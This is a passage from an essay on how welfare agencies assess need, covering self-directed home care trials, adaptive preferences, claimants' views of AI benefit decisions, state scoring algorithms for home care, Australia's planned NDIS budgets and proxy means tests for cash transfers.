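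People seem to have known which carers would turn up, which a care plan listing hours and tasks does not record. Among older people in Arkansas and New Jersey who had both the allowance and a paid carer, 57 per cent had hired a son or daughter. Among younger Arkansas adults with paid care, 8 per cent of those offered the allowance said a carer had failed to come as scheduled, compared with 29 per cent of those left with agencies. Those offered the allowance received fewer hours of care in total, about 97 a fortnight compared with 120, but still reported fewer unmet needs.

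But some of the gain came from having any paid care at all. Arkansas agencies were short of workers, and only 68 per cent of younger adults in the agency group had paid help at nine months, compared with 95 per cent of those offered the allowance. After adjusting for how much of the planned benefit each person received, Brown and colleagues report that the allowance group still did better. This suggests that choice itself helped, but the evidence is weaker than the randomized evidence for the overall result, because people who received more of their planned care may have differed in other ways.

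The programme also cost more. Dale and Brown (2005) found that Arkansas spent $4,605 per person on personal care in the first year for people offered the programme and $2,349 for the agency group. Lower spending on nursing homes and other services offset part of this difference, so total Medicaid costs were $1,531 higher. Among people who had enrolled early enough to have a second year of data, the difference in total costs fell to $500 and was not statistically significant. New Jersey's total costs were $861 higher in the first year, a difference that could be due to chance, and $2,379 higher in the second. Florida's were $1,772 higher in the first year and $2,718 higher in the second. Agency care in Arkansas cost less largely because much of it was never delivered. Nearly a quarter of the agency group got no paid personal care, and the rest got 68 per cent of the hours they were entitled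 to.

Only 6 to 10 per cent of eligible adults volunteered, and they may have been unusually unhappy with agencies or unusually good at managing helpers. Relatives and other proxies answered for most of the older participants. When a proxy was also the paid carer, which was much more common in the allowance group, interviewers skipped the questions about unmet need and satisfaction. Carlson and colleagues accept that these omissions may have exaggerated the effect on unmet need. In Arkansas, they found no significant effect on unmet need among people whose proxies answered.

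Self-direction has spread nonetheless. Over 1.1 million Americans manage their own services, according to *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019). Whether older people benefit as much as younger ones is still disputed, as Zhang and Forder (2025) note in *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults*.

The trials are good evidence for following people's wants about the form of help. They are much weaker evidence for letting people name their own amount, since a care plan set the budget. The trials also could not have refuted the argument that people have authority over the form of their help, because even if the people with allowances had fared somewhat worse, they could still have said that the choice of who bathes them was theirs.

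### Three ways a want can mislead

People's requests depend on more than their needs. Suppose that 200 of an agency's 1,000 clients need help at night. A request for night care is evidence of need only if those 200 are more likely to ask than the other 800, some of whom would like the company. The invented figures below show how three common problems change what the agency can infer.

| Situation | Share of the 200 who ask | Share of the 800 who ask | Chance that someone who asks is in need | Chance that someone who doesn't ask is in need |
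|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows about night care and answers frankly | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Half of those in need who would have asked no longer want it | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| Half of all clients have never heard of night care | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Clients expect a request to bring extra hours | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |

The second row describes adaptive preferences, which Jon Elster discusses in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox does not notice that his preference has changed, so asking him about it will not reveal the problem.

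Amartya Sen worried that deprived people would look well off on any measure of satisfaction because they had learned to expect so little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were a notably deprived group, but only 2.5 per cent of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

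If an agency cancels a man's Sunday visits for a year, he might phone to complain every week at first, then once a month, and then not at all. At his next assessment, he might say that he likes to stay in bed on Sundays. An allocator that works from requests will register no demand. He may still want the visits but see no point in saying so, in which case he will probably accept a firm offer at once. If his preference has really adapted, he may need a few Sundays with a carer before he wants the visits again. Elster thought that adapted preferences tend to reverse when the options return, while preferences that come from experience tend to last. So if the man tries the visits and still declines them, he probably does like to stay in bed.

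Missing information, by contrast, makes silence much weaker evidence. In the table, a request is as informative as before, because the clients who know about night care still ask for it at the same rates. Florida's low take-up of the allowance shows how easily an agency could misread silence. The state expected people to contact a counsellor themselves, and many feared that they would be "on their own" once they gave up their case manager. Some counsellors wrongly believed that they should keep their distance. Arkansas gave counsellors 45 days to help each person produce a plan, and more than 80 per cent of those offered the allowance had it by the third month. An allocator that treated take-up as a revealed preference would conclude that older Floridians cared much less about controlling their care than older Arkansans did, when much of the gap may reflect how the two states explained and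 ran the programme.

Strategic reporting means shading an answer to get a better result. If an agency grants 80 per cent of the hours people request, someone who wants 20 hours does best to ask for 25. If everyone does this, the agency may cut the rate to 64 per cent, and she then has to ask for about 31. A neighbour who still honestly asks for 20 gets fewer than 13. As the last row of the table shows, strategic reporting makes a request less informative but makes not asking more informative, because hardly anyone in need passes up a request that might succeed.

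An agency can remove much of this incentive by fixing the amount before it asks about the form. A person with $300 to spend gains nothing by pretending she would rather hire her niece than her neighbour, and the same holds for a choice between cash and food of equal cost or between two vacant flats. Florida did not separate the two decisions. Counsellors who helped people write spending plans could also revise the care plans that set their budgets, and children and younger adults ended up with 20 to 30 per cent more than their original plans authorised. Exaggeration could explain the increase, but so could needs that the first assessor missed and the counsellors uncovered. New Jersey kept the decisions separate by having Medicaid nurses do the reassessments.

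### Dismissing a request as adaptive

Everyone's wants are shaped partly by the options they have had, so an official can call almost any want adaptive. If the person insists she means it, he can treat her insistence as further evidence of adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to this treatment of disabled people who say they are content to be disabled. A critic who attributes their contentment to adaptation has usually assumed already that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute.

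One reply is that adaptation shrinks wants towards what is on offer, so it gives an agency a reason to provide more than someone asks for but no reason to refuse a request for more. This protects the many requests that are inconvenient because they go beyond the usual service, but it does not protect every inconvenient request. A woman who wants to stay in her damp house rather than move into a care home is asking for something familiar and poor, and an official could plausibly suspect that she has given up hope of anything better.

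An official who suspects that an applicant's preference is adaptive can at least test the suspicion. He should be able to say what narrowed her options and predict that she would choose differently if she had more of them. He can then offer her, for example, a dry flat nearby and see whether she takes it. If no answer she gave would change his mind, he has stopped treating her words as evidence.

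Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), would also keep the person involved in the decision. She argues that many choices that look like self-denial are sensible bargains among bad options. A suspected adaptive preference is therefore a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, but seldom a reason to coerce her. If the woman's preference has adapted, her request is weaker evidence about what would do her good, but she still has authority over the choice because she is the one who will live in the house.

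Some philosophers would go further and say that an adapted want is not autonomous, so it has no authority either. Even if they are right, forcing her to move would not make the decision any more her own, though offering her the flat might.

### Wants about the procedure

An official who overrides a request as adaptive has to guess what the person would want in better circumstances. Experiments on AI in benefit offices suggest that outsiders are not very good at this. The wants in these experiments concern how an office decides a claim, not what the claimant receives.

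In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) first surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming benefits. Participants compared a public servant, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, with 36 AI programs that would decide it one to six weeks sooner but wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

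On average, people who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. In a second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, participants accepted an average loss of 5 points of accuracy for each week saved, and claimants again rated the AI lower, by 5.7 points. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human made no detectable difference to their preferences.

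To estimate how claimants and non-claimants trade accuracy for speed, Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs. Participants were told that public servants took 40 working days to process a claim and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of claims. Halving the wait made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program, while raising wrongful rejections by half, to 45 per cent, made them 58 points less likely. Dividing 11 by 58 gives about 0.2, so claimants would accept roughly a 2 per cent rise in wrongful rejections for a 10 per cent shorter wait. The figures for non-claimants were 19 and 64, which give a rate of 0.3. Claimants cared nearly as much about accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much about speed.

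This result is surprising because claimants are the ones who have to wait for the money. They may know something about wrongful rejections that other people don't, such as how long it takes to correct one. Participants were not asked for their reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

Non-claimants overestimated how warmly claimants would view the AI, by 6.4 points in the first experiment and 4.2 in the second, even though the British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess noticeably better. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings by 4.8 points in the first experiment, but by a statistically insignificant 0.9 in the second. In the third experiment, claimants judged fairly well how much non-claimants cared about speed, but misjudged how much they cared about accuracy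 by 8 points, about the same error as non-claimants made about claimants.

These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and they come from online volunteers judging imaginary programs. The first two experiments took place in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and attitudes to AI may have shifted since.

An office could let each claimant choose between a human and an AI, but everyone the AI handles faces the same balance of speed and accuracy. No claimant has the authority to set that balance alone, and an agency that consults the public will mostly hear from non-claimants. In the first experiment, claimants made up 21 per cent of those who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'.

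## Home care and disability support: need as a cut-off and a budget

People in the Cash and Counseling trials could choose who washed and dressed them only because their states had already accepted that they needed care. To get most of the home care that Medicaid funds, an applicant must pass a test, called the institutional level of care, showing that she needs as much help as a nursing home would provide. The test dates from 1981, when Congress let states pay for more care at home, partly to save money on nursing homes. Federal law requires the test but does not define it, so each state writes its own definition and scoring rule.

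Upturn, an American advocacy group that wants universal home care, obtained the scoring rules of Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. All five use the same questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment, though Mississippi and New Jersey add questions. When two of them reach different results from the same answers, the difference comes from their scoring rules.

### One applicant in New Jersey and Washington, DC

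An assessor visits the applicant and works through more than 250 questions. For activities such as bathing, dressing, eating and moving about, the assessor records the most help the applicant needed in the past three days. A rating of 0 means no help, 1 means help setting things up, 2 means supervision, and 3 means limited help. The scale continues to 5 for maximal help and 6 for complete dependence. The state's algorithm then uses only some of the answers, from 12 in New Jersey to more than 70 in Nebraska.

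New Jersey accepts anyone who fits one of three profiles of need. Under the first, a person must need at least limited help with three daily activities. Under the other two, people with certain cognitive problems qualify if they need supervision with three activities. Washington instead adds up points, and an applicant needs 9 out of 31. A rating of 1, 2 or 3 on a daily activity earns one point, and a rating of 5 earns three.

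Suppose an 81-year-old applicant, Ruth, has arthritis in her hands and hips. Her memory is good, and she has no other difficulties that either rule counts.

| Activity | Ruth's rating | New Jersey | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 3 | Counts | 1 point |
| Dressing her lower body | 3 | Counts | 1 point |
| Moving around her home | 3 | Counts | 1 point |
| All other activities | 0 | Do not count | 0 points |
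| Result | | Has the 3 activities required: eligible | Has 3 of the 9 points required: ineligible |

Ruth qualifies in New Jersey but falls six points short in Washington. She would qualify in Washington on these three activities alone only if she needed maximal help with all of them, which would give her exactly 9 points.

Each rule ignores differences that the other counts. In New Jersey, Ruth's eligibility is the same whether she needs a steadying hand in the bath or needs someone else to do all the washing. In Washington, a person who needs a helper only to lay out her clothes gets the same point as one who needs help putting them on.

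The real Missouri client whose answers Upturn ran through all five rules had heart failure, diabetes, lung disease and severe pain, and had survived a stroke. The client scored 87.5 points in Mississippi, where 50 are enough, but only 9 of the 18 needed in Missouri and 7 of the 9 needed in Washington. Many of the client's ratings were for set-up help, which earns no points in Missouri except for eating. The rules can therefore disagree widely, since the same answers came to 175 per cent of Mississippi's cut-off and 50 per cent of Missouri's. The case cannot show how often they disagree, because Upturn used the record of someone who had already lost care under Missouri's new rule.

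### How the wording of a need changes what is owed

Small exclusions in the wording of a question can also change who qualifies. The interRAI question about bathing leaves out washing one's hair and back. Nebraska's regulations used to include washing hair, but the state deleted it after a consultancy, Optumas, recommended bringing the regulations closer to the questionnaire. Washington's previous assessment covered preparing meals as part of eating, but the new algorithm doesn't, so someone who can eat without help but can't cook loses any credit for needing meals prepared.

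Missouri applies the same regulations to nursing homes and home care but assesses people differently for each. For home care, the question about moving around excludes stairs, so a woman who can't climb stairs may score higher if she asks to enter a nursing home than if she asks to stay in her own home. The home care algorithm also counts the therapy sessions a person attended in the past week, while the nursing home form counts the sessions she is supposed to have. If her therapist was ill that week, she could get no points for therapy under the home care algorithm and 3 on the nursing home form.

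In a well-known British case that involved no algorithm, the outcome depended mostly on how a need was worded. Elaine McDonald, a former principal dancer with Scottish Ballet, had a stroke in 1999 that left her unsteady on her feet. She had a bladder condition that made her urinate about three times a night, and she could not reach a commode safely without help. The council in Kensington and Chelsea, in London, paid for a night-time carer for a while. In 2008 it decided to provide incontinence pads and absorbent sheets instead, which would save about £22,000 a year. McDonald was not incontinent, and she thought it an affront to her dignity to be treated as if she were.

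The council's assessment of July 2008 recorded that she needed help to use the commode at night. Pads could not meet that need, because they would not help her get to the commode. In care reviews in November 2009 and April 2010, the council described her need more broadly, as a need to manage safely at night, which pads could meet. It argued that pads would carry less risk of a fall and give her more privacy than help from a carer would.

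In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled for the council by four to one. Lady Hale dissented because she thought that McDonald needed help to reach the commode, and that protection from urine was a different need. She pointed out that the council's reasoning would also allow it to leave someone who could control her bowels lying in her own faeces until morning. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that the council had breached McDonald's right to respect for her private life, but only for the year before the first review, when the council's own assessment still recorded that she needed help with the commode.

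Neither McDonald's physical condition nor her wishes had changed between the two periods. Under the first description she needs a carer, while under the second she needs safety and a carer is her preferred way of getting it, which a council short of money may refuse. An agency that describes needs broadly enough can turn almost any request into a mere preference. An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and describe a need too narrowly. Writing "needs a carer from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m." would have ruled out every cheaper option, including ones McDonald might have liked.

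### Budgets, vendors and the case for standard tools

Upturn argues that states use level-of-care algorithms to control spending, and that the language of measurement hides this. Its best evidence is from Missouri. In 2017 the legislature there changed the rules for long-term care to spend less, and raised the cut-off for home care from 21 points to 24. Officials then worried that people who ought to keep their care were losing it, and a consultancy designed a new scoring rule. Upturn and a legal aid organisation tested the first version on a sample of assessments and found that it would disqualify as many as 66 per cent of current clients. Mercer, another consultancy, put the figure for a later version at 19 per cent. The state estimated that the final version, fully in force since October 2024, would remove 8 to 9 per cent.

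In Upturn's view, Missouri adjusted the rule until it produced a number of cuts that the state could accept. That is plausible, but an honest official would also revise and retest a draft rule that excluded the wrong people. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking whether the people who lost care under the final version needed less help than those who kept it. Missouri did not audit that version, and its estimate gives only the number of people who would lose care.

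The minutes of Nebraska's meetings with Optumas are more direct evidence. The consultants found that Nebraska would accept a larger share of applicants than five other states, and told officials that it was up to them whether to "tighten it up". They added that some states adjust their rules when budgets change. A Nebraska official replied that wrongly turning someone away was a greater concern than wrongly accepting someone, and the state kept its generous rule. It had asked Optumas from the start to keep the effect on eligibility small. The minutes are strong evidence that a cut-off is a policy choice, but weaker evidence that tight budgets generally explain strict rules, because Nebraska used the same kind of tool to avoid making cuts.

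Vendors influenced the rules in less obvious ways. Washington used to ask about the previous seven days, but switched to three because interRAI's questionnaire covers three. Advocates objected that three days are too few to capture a condition that comes and goes. They also asked the city to put the questionnaire online, and the city replied that its licence forbade this. InterRAI sells the form and manual for $71.95. Washington reassessed 1,591 people in roughly the first nine months of its new process, and 14 per cent of them lost their home care.

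The agencies have a reasonable case for standard tools. Federal rules require a standardised assessment, and without one an applicant's chances may depend on which nurse visits. Mercer told Nebraska that a good instrument replaces "subjectivity with objectivity and inconsistency with consistency". Washington defended the three-day period by saying that people remember recent days more accurately, and offered to reschedule or repeat an assessment if those days had been unusual. Researchers have found that interRAI's ratings agree well with older scales of function and cognition.

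But these studies tested the questionnaire, not the scoring rules that states attach to it. Agreement between assessors also doesn't show that they judged need correctly. If a woman's joints are bad one week in three, two assessors who visit in a good week can agree that she needs no help. To show that its cut-off is accurate, a state would need evidence about the people just above and just below it, but most of the evaluations Upturn found had measured only how many people each rule made eligible.

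Upturn concludes that no level-of-care algorithm can be good, because the need for a cut-off comes from a refusal to fund care for everyone. This conclusion depends more on its political aims than on its comparison of the five rules. Upturn concedes that a universal system would have finite resources, and suggests that people could then help choose which of their own services came first. Somebody would still have to decide how much each person got. Upturn's own work demonstrates one advantage of a written rule over a nurse's judgement, which is that outsiders who obtain the rule can run a real case through it and see where the points went.

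### Arkansas and the average person

After an applicant passes the eligibility test, the state still has to decide how many hours of help to provide. In Arkansas, a nurse used to recommend the number for each client. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, and his hours fell to 32, although his condition had not changed.

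The algorithm placed each client in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, a type of classification first used to pay nursing homes. Researchers recorded how much staff time residents used and looked for traits that divided them into groups with similar use. The home care version first checks whether a person receives intensive rehabilitation or treatments such as a ventilator. It then checks for certain medical conditions, then for cognitive and behavioural problems, and classifies everyone else by physical function alone. It divides most of these categories further by how much help a person needs with daily activities. Arkansas assigned a number of weekly hours to each group.

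People in the same group can still need very different amounts of care. Björkgren, Fries and Shugarman (2000), who adapted the groups to home care using data from Michigan, found that they explained about a third of the variation in what clients' care cost, including unpaid care. To see what this would mean for a client, suppose that the hours people need have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 a week, and that the groups explain a third of the variance. The typical distance between a person's need and the average for her group is then

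15 × √(1 − 1/3) ≈ 12 hours a week.

Sorting people into groups has reduced the typical error from 15 hours to about 12. In a nursing home with 100 residents, the differences from the group averages mostly cancel out if they are independent, so the home's payment is off by about 1.2 hours per resident. The home can also move staff from a resident who needs less than the average to one who needs more. Ledgerwood had no one else's spare hours to draw on if his own fell short, so the method could be fairly good for paying institutions but still bad for setting his hours of help.

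The groups also reflect the care people received, which is not always the care they needed. Bradshaw's comparative need has the same weakness.

The software also contained errors. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that an outside vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Cerebral palsy was also miscoded, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. These errors came to light after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and witnesses had to explain the calculations in court. Correcting the errors would have helped the people they affected, but the state would still have given everyone in a group the same number of hours.

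Arkansas defended the change as a way to make decisions more consistent, because under the old system two nurses could give similar clients different hours. That was a real fault, but under the new system a nurse who could see that the result was too low had no power to raise it.

The courts ruled against the state on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge found that its notices did not adequately explain to clients why their hours were falling. Ledgerwood and other clients then sued in state court, where a judge temporarily stopped the state from using the groups to cut their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. None of the judges decided how many hours Ledgerwood needed, and the state could still adopt another formula if it followed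 the right steps. In 2019 it began using one that allows set amounts of time for particular tasks.

### Australia's planned disability budgets

Australia intends to calculate a sum of money instead of a number of hours. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for disabled people, and National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) staff currently build each person's budget from the cost of individual supports. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) describes the replacement, in which an NDIA assessor will interview the person with an adapted form of the sixth version of the I-CAN, a questionnaire whose full name is the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs.

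The interview covers 12 domains:

- mobility
- domestic life
- self-care
- communication
- community, social and civic life
- learning and applying knowledge
- general tasks and demands
- lifelong learning
- relationships
- behaviour of concern
- mental and emotional health
- physical health

Each domain has four to ten parts, 54 in all. Self-care, for example, consists of eating and drinking, personal care, toileting and dressing. The assessor records how often and how much support the person needs with each part. A second questionnaire covers living arrangements, work and help from family. Some people will also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for needs such as wound care or a modified car.

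The agency will then work out an amount for each of 18 categories of support. It will base the amount on quotes for complex home modifications, on preset funding levels for behaviour support, and on hours multiplied by a price for help at home. It will adjust the amounts for people in remote areas and reduce the funding for help at home according to how often relatives help and how long they are likely to continue.

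Suppose the interview shows that a man needs 20 hours of help a week at home, and his sister provides 5 of them. At an invented price of $70 an hour, the remaining 15 hours come to $54,600 a year. With another $8,000 for community activities and $6,000 for therapy, his budget is $68,600. If the assessor decides that his sister can't be relied on, and he has to pay for all 20 hours, his budget rises by $18,200, which is more than his therapy and community funding combined. The department has not yet published its actual calculations. In August 2026 it promised details later in the year, after more testing.

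Once the agency has set the amount, people will have a good deal of choice about the form of help. They will be able to move money between the eight flexible categories, which include therapy and help at home, and plans will last for up to five years. They must spend money in the other categories, such as home modifications, on its stated purpose. The government also plans to exclude some items, including electronic noise-cancelling headphones. An autistic person who finds a supermarket unbearable without headphones could therefore use flexible funding to pay someone to do the shopping, but not to buy the headphones.

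Staff will have less discretion over the size of a person's budget than they have now. An NDIA official called a delegate will check the assessor's report and review the budget before approving the plan, but the delegate will have to follow the calculation in the rules. For community activities, the department proposes a default amount "rather than an amount determined through delegate discretion". Delegates will still be able to order a replacement assessment if a person has concerns about the first one.

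Appeals will have a similar limit. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (January 2026), internal reviewers and the Administrative Review Tribunal will check whether the delegate applied the rules correctly to the assessment and the budget. A person can't appeal against the assessment on its own. He can ask for a replacement assessment as part of an internal review, but it may lower his assessed needs. If the assessment is accurate and the agency has followed every step, he seems unlikely to win by showing that the budget won't buy enough help. The quality of the formula therefore matters much more than it would if a tribunal could award him more money.

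The NDIA has said that the I-CAN is not an algorithm. That is a fair description of the interview, in which one person asks questions and records another's answers. But the method that turns those answers into a budget is an algorithm, because it follows a fixed series of steps, whether a computer or a clerk carries them out. Whatever the agency calls it, participants mainly need to know what the steps are and who can depart from them.

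As of December 2026, the new method does not yet set anyone's budget. The government had planned to start in mid-2026, but after public consultation the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing postponed the start to 1 April 2027. Adults will move over gradually from then, and the department expects to have moved all participants by December 2030. Each person's existing plan continues until they have a new one. A separate law passed in August 2026 has already made it harder to get a plan reassessed early. According to the NDIS (2026), only participants and their formal representatives can now request a reassessment, they must show a significant and lasting change in needs or circumstances, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether to reassess.

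The evidence that the method works is incomplete. The consultation paper calls it "independently validated", but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules* (2026), from the same month, describes testing and validation of the tool as still under way with participants and the University of Melbourne. Amaze (2026), an Australian autism organisation, complained in March that nobody had yet tested the tool's validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people.

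Riches and colleagues (2009), who developed the I-CAN, reported that different assessors gave similar ratings with an earlier version, but that its scores were less successful at explaining the hours of support people were receiving. That weakness might not matter in an interview that helps a person and a planner talk about support, but it matters a great deal if the agency uses the answers to set hours and then a budget. The weak link between scores and hours could also mean that the old hours were badly matched to need, in which case a tool that reproduced them would be worse. Researchers could find out whether this is so by asking clinicians and participants if the budgets from the agency's mock assessments would be enough to live on.

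Older Australians already receive funding through an algorithm. The Integrated Assessment Tool, which set Graham Crossan's level of support, assigns each person to one of eight classifications, much as Arkansas put its clients into groups. When the programme began in November 2025, the lowest classification was worth about $10,700 a year and the highest about $78,100. The seventh and eighth were about $20,000 apart, so a slightly different answer about washing or walking could change the funding of someone near that boundary by more than the lowest classification's full annual amount. The disability method should produce smaller jumps where it multiplies hours by a price, because each extra hour of assessed need adds only the price of that hour. Where it uses set funding levels, people just below a boundary will have the same problem as those just below one in aged care.

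## Cash benefits: need as estimated poverty

A government that gives poor families cash has to find out which families are poor. Rich countries can look up most people's earnings in tax records. Where most people farm or sell from a stall, nobody keeps such records, and officials who ask about income have to take the answer on trust. A proxy means test estimates a family's poverty from things an official can see, such as what the walls of the house are made of and whether there is a motorbike outside.

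### How a proxy means test works

Surveyors first visit a sample of households and record in detail what each one consumes, along with its visible traits. A statistician fits a regression that predicts consumption from the traits. Programme staff then record only the traits of each applicant, which takes far less time, and apply the regression's weights to get an estimate. In the notation of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a household with traits x gets the estimate

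μ(x) = E[Y | X = x],

which is the average consumption Y of households with those traits. The programme pays every household whose estimate is below the cut-off.

Imagine that a survey produced this formula, in dollars per person a month:

estimate = 50 + 20 for brick walls + 25 for a motorbike − 5 for each child.

Five households apply. The poverty line is $60, and the programme uses the same figure as its cut-off.

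| Household | Brick walls | Motorbike | Children | Estimate | Actual consumption | Poor? | Gets cash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 3 | $35 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | 4 | $50 | $55 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | 1 | $65 | $75 | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | 3 | $80 | $45 | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | 0 | $95 | $120 | No | No |

Household D is poor because its main earner fell ill in the spring. The family still has its brick walls and motorbike, and the formula has no term for illness. The programme therefore misses one of the three poor households.

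To reach D, the programme has to raise the cut-off above $80, but then it also pays C, which is not poor but has a lower estimate than D. Exclusion error falls from a third to zero, while inclusion error rises from zero to a quarter of the recipients. The programme also has to pay four households instead of two, so it must double its budget or halve each payment. Lowering the cut-off to $40 would save money, but the programme would then pay only A and miss two of the three poor households.

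### Villagers and a formula in Indonesia

Errors like these caused serious trouble in Indonesia. In 2005 the government began a programme that paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households, which it chose using lists from neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of the money went to households that were not poor, and that the programme missed 47 per cent of poor households. When the government revived the payments in 2008, people protested about the lists, and over 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

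In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing recipients. They randomly assigned one method to each of 640 neighbourhoods, which averaged 54 households. Recipients got a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

In 209 neighbourhoods, officials went door to door recording 49 indicators, including roof type, televisions and the household head's education. A computer scored the answers with a formula for each district, and the households with the lowest scores got the money.

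In another 214, the residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best off. He drew household name cards in random order, asked whether each household was better or worse off than those already on the string, and hung the card in its place. The meetings averaged about an hour and forty minutes, and 45 per cent of households attended. The lowest-ranked households got the money, and the government promised not to interfere.

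The other 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid. Residents ranked households in the same way, but they knew that officials would check the ranking. Officials then applied the proxy means test to the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and used the scores to choose the recipients.

Beforehand, surveyors had measured the consumption of about nine households in each neighbourhood and asked each household to place itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Nobody had mentioned any payment yet, so people had little reason to exaggerate their poverty.

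In the table, a household is poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The figures for the ranking and the hybrid are the proxy means test's average plus the estimated difference.

| | Proxy means test | Residents' ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households placed on the wrong side | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households that got nothing | 52% | 54% | 53% |
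| Non-poor households that got the money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Correlation with households' own view of their poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Households that respondents would add to the list | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Households that respondents would take off it | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The proxy means test was slightly more accurate when judged by household consumption. Its lead of three percentage points was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and most of it came from households near the poverty line. The residents identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did. Alatas and colleagues simulated a national programme paying about $10 a month and found no significant difference between the methods' effects on poverty. However, they had fixed the number of payments in each neighbourhood, which limited the formula's lead. They calculate that the lead would have been six points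 if the formula could have been used to shift payments to poorer neighbourhoods.

All three methods missed more than half of the poor, although some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the consumption survey. The 49 indicators explained an average of 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, and estimates from such a regression tend to be closer to the average than actual consumption is. Families who consume $40 less than the average will typically get estimates only about $19 below it (0.48 × 40 ≈ 19), so the poorest families appear better off than they are.

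Residents were much happier with their own rankings. They made about 60 per cent fewer complaints than people in neighbourhoods that used the proxy means test, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate.

The formula could estimate consumption more accurately than residents did and still be less accepted, because residents also considered how well a household could earn a living. They did know about consumption, since their rankings contained information about it that the 49 indicators lacked. But if two households consumed the same amount and one was headed by a widow, they tended to rank the widow's household as poorer. That is an error by the government's definition, although a widow with no way to earn more may well have the stronger claim.

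Meetings alone don't seem to have satisfied people. Residents of the hybrid neighbourhoods also held meetings, but they were no more satisfied with the programme than people who only had a visit from an official. They apparently wanted their ranking to decide who got the money, or at least wanted the list of recipients to match it.

Critics of community ranking fear that local leaders will favour their relatives. Alatas and colleagues tested this by inviting only leaders to half of the meetings, and the error rate did not change. Leaders' relatives were less likely to get the money than other households with similar incomes. This is reassuring, but the payment was $3, and leaders might behave differently if they were handing out a monthly income.

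### Cheaper data and flexible payments

Newer systems try to improve on the proxy means test by using other data. Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, had enough money in its second phase for 29 per cent of the people registered in eligible areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) estimated people's poverty from their mobile phone records and simulated who would have received the money. The phone model missed 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than choosing whole areas would have, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that required a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

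Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), whose work *AllotNet* cites, made a similar comparison in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was again more accurate than phone records, but phone records were much cheaper. A government without household data may reasonably choose phone records, though it will need another way to reach people without phones.

Other researchers use the same data but set payments differently. A cut-off pays a household just below it the same as one far below. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* drops the cut-off and allows payments of any size, chosen to minimize the remaining poverty. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) also adjusts payments for how reliable each estimate is.

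Suppose two households each have an estimate of $50 against a poverty line of $60, so each seems $10 short. Households in their area average $70. If the first estimate is fairly reliable, the programme might weight it at 0.8 and the area average at 0.2, which gives $54 and a shortfall of $6. If the second is less reliable and gets a weight of 0.6, the result is $58 and a shortfall of $2. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the errors, a rule of this general kind does at least as well on average as paying the raw shortfalls, and sometimes better. But the second household would get a third as much as the first only because the government has worse data about it, and an official would struggle to justify that to the household.

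### Whether the poorest gain the most

Even a perfect estimate of poverty would not show who would gain most from the money. Haushofer and colleagues studied 4,749 households in rural Kenya that were eligible for a charity's transfers of about $1,000. The charity had used a simple proxy means test to select roughly the poorest 35 to 40 per cent of households in each village, so the study compares poor households with one another.

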